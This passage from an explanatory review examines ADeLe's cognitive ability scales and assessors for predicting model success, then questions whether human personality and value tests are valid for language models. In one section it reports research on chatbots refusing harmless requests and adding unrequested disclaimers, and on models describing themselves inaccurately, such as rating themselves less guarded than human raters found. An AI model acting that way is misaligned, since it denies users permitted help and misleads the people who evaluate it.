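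The profiles also showed how different ways of improving a model affect different abilities. Larger models had more knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, were better at logical and quantitative reasoning and at picking out relevant information. They were also better at understanding other minds, though this surprising result rests on only about 300 questions. The gains from size diminished, and in both the Llama and DeepSeek families the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest.

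The scales also help with the dispute over whether AI can reason. The ADeLe Team notes in an article for Microsoft that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. Both results can be right, and it is more useful to ask up to what level a model can reason than whether it can.

### How well do the ratings predict success?

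The team made its main predictions with assessors rather than the ability profiles. An assessor is a model trained to predict whether a given AI system will succeed on a given question. ADeLe's assessor is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. For each of the 15 AI systems, the team trained it on the demand levels and unguessability of past questions and on whether the system had answered them correctly.

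The researchers compared it with two other assessors that worked from the text of the question. One used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as lists of numbers. The other was a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers fine-tuned. Both also learned from each model's past results, so none of the three assessors can predict how a new model will perform until someone has tested it on many questions.

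The results are AUROC values, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| AI system | New questions from | ADeLe ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Seen tasks | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o | Unseen tasks | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o | Unseen benchmarks | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| o1 | Seen tasks | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| o1 | Unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
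| o1 | Unseen benchmarks | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Average of 15 models | Seen tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Average of 15 models | Unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Average of 15 models | Unseen benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On average, ADeLe's ratings did no better than fine-tuning on familiar tasks, modestly better on unseen tasks, and better by a larger margin on unseen benchmarks. These averages give more weight to the more accurate models. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the advantage on unseen benchmarks almost disappeared. Zhou and colleagues partly attribute the weaker results for strong models to a shortage of very hard questions. That is plausible, but today's leading systems resemble o1 more than GPT-4o, so the smaller advantage for o1 is probably the better guide to how the method would do now.

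ADeLe's assessor gave more reliable probabilities than the alternatives. On unseen benchmarks, its predictions differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the assessor took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, while fine-tuning took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

These probabilities could support the rule that Stillwell and his co-authors proposed for clinics, in which a doctor reviews only the outputs that an evaluation marks as doubtful. For example, o1 got 84% of the questions right. By the same bell-curve arithmetic as for the Facebook predictions, an assessor with an AUROC of 0.71 can correctly classify about 65% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 102 of the 157 wrong ones, along with 293 right ones. Of the answers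 it didn't flag, 9% would be wrong, compared with 16% without any checking. That is an improvement, but far from enough for unsupervised medical decisions.

Some descriptions of ADeLe make it sound more accurate than this. The ADeLe Team writes in its Microsoft article that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. In the preprint, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on new questions from tasks the assessor had already seen, not the share of correct predictions. The AUROC for unseen tasks is 0.85. The team has also attributed the predictions to matching a model's profile with a question's demands. That matching formula had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the trained assessor on seen tasks.

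The preprint's baselines also leave room for doubt. It did not compare ADeLe with a leading language model's forecast of which questions GPT-4o would fail, or with GPT-4o's confidence in its answers. Either might have been harder to beat than an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Are these the right abilities?

The 19 measures evidently contain much of the same information, so good predictions don't prove that the 18 scales correspond to 18 real abilities. An assessor using only six of the measures had an average AUROC of 0.74 on unseen benchmarks, compared with 0.75 using all 19. On seen tasks, an assessor reached 0.74 using only atypicality, volume and unguessability, which are not abilities. When the researchers removed those three and kept the rest, the result fell only from 0.84 to 0.83.

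The ADeLe Team writes that the initial choice of scales matters little, provided that researchers then test how well the scales explain and predict performance. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants forecasts, but it raises a problem for explanations. If quite different scales would have predicted the same failure, the prediction can't establish that, say, a lack of critical thinking caused it. To show that, researchers would have to change one demand of a question while keeping the others constant, and check whether the model's success changed as expected.

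It is also unclear whether a level means the same thing on every scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody had calibrated the levels against human populations. Zhou, Sun and Hernández-Orallo co-wrote the paper, but Stillwell did not. The researchers collected people's results on school assessments and reasoning tests, and asked language models to estimate how the world's population would do on the same questions. On the recalibrated scales, current AI was further ahead of humans in knowledge than in other abilities. A 4 in natural science and a 4 in logical reasoning on the original scales may therefore not be equally impressive. However, *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* treats the extrapolation to the world's population as too fragile to rely on for now.

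### Newer models and outside uses

Developers have released much stronger models since the preprint, and the questions are not hard enough for them. No question in the first version is rated above 5, and o1 could already answer many at that level. An ability score above 5 is therefore an extrapolation, and it depends on the researchers' assumption, built into the curve, that success falls to zero at level 20.

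The questions also represent only part of what people use AI for. They are all text, and models answer them without tools or further interaction. The team excluded tasks that required long answers or had several valid ones, because automatic grading would have been unreliable. This leaves out much of a medical assistant's work, such as explaining a diagnosis to a worried patient. The results also provide little evidence about agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks and can recover from their own mistakes.

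The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* covers 21 models and finds steady progress on every group of scales, with the best models scoring above 5 on all of them. Between mid-2023 and mid-2024, the leading models overtook good 13- to 14-year-old students on every group of scales that allowed a comparison. The paper notes that the data include no Claude models and that estimates above 5 are less robust.

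In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) at Thomson Reuters, Oxford and Imperial College London used 16 of the scales to choose a small sample of questions from which to estimate a model's score on a whole benchmark. They tested this on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely difficult questions, with six models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7. With 1% of the questions, their estimates had an average error of 3.5 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for a random sample. With 2%, the errors were 2.9 and 3.2, so most of the advantage over random sampling disappeared. No method was consistently best across the individual benchmarks in a second, easier collection.

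This is independent evidence that the ratings still help predict how recent models perform. It also suggests that GPT-4o can usefully rate questions it could not answer itself. But Bean and colleagues predicted total scores, and a predicted total can be accurate even if many predictions for individual questions are wrong. They did not test ADeLe's more ambitious claim that the ratings can predict success on individual questions.

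### One number or eighteen?

The best-known alternatives to ADeLe summarise a model's ability in a single number. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Epoch Capability Index combines results from many benchmarks using item response theory.

The ADeLe Team regards both the time horizon and the Epoch index as too simple to explain or predict much. They describe the time horizon as very similar to their own volume scale, which they published a few weeks earlier, and argue that adding other abilities greatly improves predictions. They object to the Epoch index, as they do to factor analysis, because its scale shifts as Epoch adds models and benchmarks. A model's ADeLe profile doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model, but it does depend partly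 on the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues concede that their way of isolating each ability depends on how the demands happen to correlate in their collection.

A single number also has advantages. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that a time horizon is easy to understand, has no upper limit and doesn't depend on which other models evaluators include. Anyone can picture a four-hour task, but a score of 4 in "conceptualisation, learning and abstraction" needs explaining. Romero and colleagues also say METR's approach makes comparisons between people and AI more meaningful, although they consider its sample of people narrow.

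METR also measured how long people took on its tasks, while ADeLe's volume ratings are a language model's estimates. Each level of volume represents roughly a tenfold increase in time, and the best models' volume scores have risen linearly, which implies exponential growth in the length of task they can manage. This matches the trend in METR's results despite the difference in method.

The preprint supports using more than one dimension to predict individual successes and failures, since the full set of measures did better than volume, atypicality and unguessability together. But the team showed this on exam-style questions, most of which take a person minutes or hours at most. It remains unclear whether an 18-part profile would be better than a time horizon at predicting if an agent can finish a week-long software project.

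## Do personality and value tests work on language models?

Personality questionnaires have no correct answers, unlike the questions ADeLe's developers used, so an evaluator has to decide whether a language model's ratings of itself mean anything. In their 2023 paper, Wang, Stillwell and their colleagues warned against taking such ratings at face value. They noted that other researchers were already giving models human personality tests, assuming that training on human writing produces human-like traits. They gave two reasons why a questionnaire validated on people may not be valid for a model.

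One reason to doubt these tests is that trivial changes can alter a model's answers. People answer a personality question in much the same way however a researcher words it, but reversing the order of the questions can change a model's answers substantially. The model may be choosing likely responses based on its training data rather than reporting a trait. Another reason is that the signs of a trait may differ in machines. Quick thinking is a sign of intelligence in people, but small language models usually respond faster than large ones without being more intelligent. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) compares using human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

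Some tests give more stable results than others. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality designed for humans, and found that the results were moderately reliable when they varied the questions and prompts.

### A personality test for simulated people

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Stillwell's centre made a much more thorough attempt to validate a personality test for models. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2025. Luning Sun, who co-wrote the 2023 warning, is also an author of this paper. Stillwell is not, but the team thanks him for helping it get access to a research tool.

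The team used two Big Five questionnaires, with 300 and 44 statements, and 11 tests of related matters such as aggression and creativity. To approximate a sample of people, they had each model answer as 1,250 simulated respondents, created by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of presenting the answer options. One biography described someone who loves mushroom ravioli, has never met their father and works in an animal shelter. The model rated each statement separately, so its earlier answers could not influence later ones.

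The researchers first checked whether answers about the same trait were consistent. They then checked whether a trait's score on one questionnaire correlated with its score on the other, and whether that correlation exceeded those with different traits by at least 0.40 on average. Finally, they compared the scores with the other 11 tests. Agreeable respondents, for example, should report less aggression, as agreeable people do. Results for six of the models show the range:

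| Model | Trained to follow instructions | Correlation for the same trait | Margin over different traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Yes | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yes | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Yes | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B | No | 0.00 | −0.02 |

All six models without instruction training failed. Of the 12 models with that training, five reached the 0.40 margin: GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and three versions of Google's PaLM.

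The team also tried to shape personality with prompts. They used 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to request one of nine levels of a trait. In 11 of the 12 models they tested this way, the scores closely followed the requested level. Moving from the lowest level to the highest changed Flan-PaLM 540B's typical score by 3.67 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but Mistral 7B Instruct's by only 0.78.

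Four models then wrote social media posts from the same prompts. The researchers estimated the personality in the posts with Apply Magic Sauce, the tool for which they thanked Stillwell. These estimates correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. The comparison favors the models because each prompt named a trait and a level, so a model could get a high correlation by following the same instruction in both tasks. Many prompts also specified extreme personalities, and a wider range of scores tends to raise a correlation.

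The results are good evidence that some large models can play a character consistently, but they don't show that a model has a personality when nobody has given it a character. The abstract of the published version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, limits its claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) drops that limit and says chatbots' personality can be "reliably tested and precisely shaped". Serapio-García's position is close to the 2023 warning. In St John's College's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, he cautions against "blindly trusting survey instruments" made for people, and says a chatbot may claim to be agreeable and then behave aggressively.

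### Testing models without a persona

An evaluator has to compare chatbots without personas to find out whether one is more anxious or reckless than another. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) compared 56 models this way in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* and concluded that the differences mostly reflect how models use a rating scale.

Their method relies on reverse-keyed statements. "I worry about things" indicates neuroticism, while "I keep my cool" indicates its absence. A neurotic person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Someone who tends to choose high numbers whatever the statement will agree with both. Meyer and colleagues describe an answer as

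answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + error

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's level of the trait and b is their bias towards high or low numbers. The value of k is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a reversed one.

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a neuroticism of 4 and no bias toward agreeing would answer 4 to "I worry about things" and 2 to "I keep my cool". A respondent with a neuroticism of 3 and a bias of 1 would answer 4 to both. A questionnaire without reversed statements like "I keep my cool" would give both respondents the same score. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that real models often answer like the second respondent, agreeing both that they are introverted and that they are extraverted.

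Meyer and colleagues used the same 300-statement questionnaire as Serapio-García's team, in which roughly half the statements are reversed, and compared the models with 20,993 people. For neuroticism, people's average answers to the reversed and unreversed statements correlated at −0.82, as they should if a trait drives the answers. The models' answers correlated at +0.68. By the formula above, (1 + r)/2, bias accounts for 9% of the differences among people and 84% of the differences among models. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

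The researchers found the same problem in tests of risk-taking, including tasks in which models chose between lotteries. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model biased toward B looks like a consistent risk-taker. On tests with few or no reversed items, models appeared more consistent than people, but on balanced tests their consistency fell to about zero. Across 29 tests, the share of reversed items almost completely predicted how reliable the models seemed (r = −0.95).

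Of the 56 models in this sample, 46 were fairly small open models with at most 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about half as much bias as the open ones, but more than twice as much as the average person. The percentages describe differences between models, so they would be high if models had much the same traits. They don't mean that 84% of any one model's neuroticism score is bias.

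Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, found that models differ very little. They first asked whether the questions make sense for a model. Some clearly don't, such as "I like to go to parties", an example from Meyer and colleagues. Zierahn's team assessed five Big Five questionnaires and found that the original items did not describe models adequately, but that items adapted for models could. They gave the best questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families.

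Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were almost indistinguishable from each other, with correlations of at least 0.92, whereas in people the Big Five are only weakly related. Comparisons of models before and after alignment training suggested that this training moves scores towards socially desirable traits. Zierahn and colleagues conclude that the scores do not measure an equivalent of human personality. In an earlier paper, *LLMs Aren’t Human* (2026), they found that models' answers did not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality.

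### Which findings conflict?

The results of Serapio-García and of Meyer can both be right, although they look contradictory, because they concern different questions. Serapio-García's team compared many personas played by the same model, while Meyer's team compared different models with no persona. Because the questionnaire is balanced, a habit of choosing high numbers could not have produced the consistent answers that the better models gave as personas. A model may play an anxious character convincingly even if its default answers don't measure anxiety.

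Studies disagree on whether personas reproduce the structure of human personality. Serapio-García and colleagues found that the better models kept the five traits reasonably distinct. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* also used prompts to steer models towards particular personalities, but found that the models' answers did not separate into five factors as people's do. The two teams used different models and prompts, so the human pattern may appear only in some set-ups.

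Researchers also disagree about how much models differ by default. In contrast to Zierahn's 3%, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports that the model's identity explains substantial variation in the answers, and that repeated tests give stable, model-specific profiles, though these are harder to recognise when the test is in another language. But a stable profile need not reflect a trait, because Meyer and colleagues found that response biases are stable too. A model's habit of choosing high numbers could identify it just as well as real extraversion.

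Some of the dispute is about what counts as a trait in a model. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, uses "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's outputs, without implying any inner psychological state. A persona can be extraverted by that definition, but the pattern is useful only if it extends beyond the questionnaire.

### Do the answers predict behaviour?

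Most of the evidence so far suggests that the tests' ability to predict behaviour is limited. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) gave 11 models a Big Five questionnaire. When the models were given personas, their answers were about as reliable as people's but hardly predicted behaviour (r of about 0.06 to 0.07). The difference from Serapio-García's 0.67 is probably due in large part to the choice of behaviour, since a social media post is an obvious place to display a personality that a prompt has just described.

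Perhaps human traits are the wrong ones to ask models about. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. The answers from 25 models formed five highly reliable factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary user requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

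The models' descriptions of themselves correlated only 0.09 on average with the human ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's answers, for example, put it slightly below average for guardedness, while the raters put it far above. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity, but with 25 models even that figure is very uncertain. The human ratings were imperfect too, but Contreras estimates that they were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78.

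Wang and colleagues recommended developing new tests for the constructs that matter in AI systems. Contreras's later results suggest that better constructs won't be enough if the tests still rely on models' descriptions of themselves.

### Measuring values from free text

Another approach is to drop the questionnaire and look for values in what a person or model writes. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this called Generative Psychometrics for Values. The team is at Peking University and does not include Stillwell, but the paper cites earlier research on values in language that he co-wrote.

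GPT-3.5 Turbo first breaks a text into short statements that each express something the writer cares about. A second model, a version of Llama 3 that the team trained for the purpose, classifies whether each statement is relevant to a value such as achievement and whether it supports or opposes that value. The statement's score is the probability of "support" minus the probability of "oppose", and the writer's score is the average over all relevant statements.

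Suppose a pupil writes in a blog that her teacher's praise made her happy, that she hopes to do well in an exam, and that she would rather see her friends than revise. With invented probabilities, the scores for achievement might be:

| Statement | Support | Oppose | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy about the teacher's praise | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Hopes to do well in the exam | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
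| Would rather see friends than revise | 0.10 | 0.70 | −0.60 |

Her average is 0.33, so she values achievement moderately. Older tools, which count words from a fixed list, could miss this because she never mentions success or ambition. They can also give false positives, for example by treating "money" as a sign that the writer values power when she has only picked some up.

Ye and colleagues tested the method on 791 blogs. About 87% of the scores for individual statements agreed with the writer's overall score, which they take as a sign of stability. But some of that agreement is automatic, because the overall score is an average of the statement scores. The relationships between values mostly matched an established theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which benevolence, for example, conflicts with power. However, for the same four broad values, the scores barely correlated with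 those of an established word-counting tool (between 0.04 and 0.09). Ye and colleagues count these correlations as support because they are positive, but the correlations are too small to show that the two tools measure the same thing.

The researchers then compared the method with questionnaires on 17 language models. On the questionnaires, nearly all values correlated positively, even those that should conflict, because some models gave high ratings to everything. Meyer's team later measured the same kind of bias. Scores from free text fitted Schwartz's theory better. They were also 86% accurate at predicting which models were safer, compared with 57% for questionnaires. However, the texts were answers to prompts from the same safety benchmark that supplied the safety scores, which makes this advantage less impressive. With only 17 models, the accuracy also varied widely from one split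 of the data to another.

The method's main weakness is that one model judges another. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their judge learned in training how values relate to each other, and that this may be why its scores fit the theory so well. If so, that fit partly reflects the judge rather than the models under test. They also warn that the judge and the model that extracts the statements may both be biased.

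Contreras's study offers some evidence that this risk is real. Besides human raters, it used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as judges, none of which rated models from its own developer. On responsiveness, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ones. The difference was barely statistically significant, so the finding needs to be replicated with more models. If it replicates, an evaluator who relied on AI judges would think the questionnaire worked far better than it does. Checking that several AI judges agree would not reveal a bias they all share, so people need to rate at least some of the same texts.
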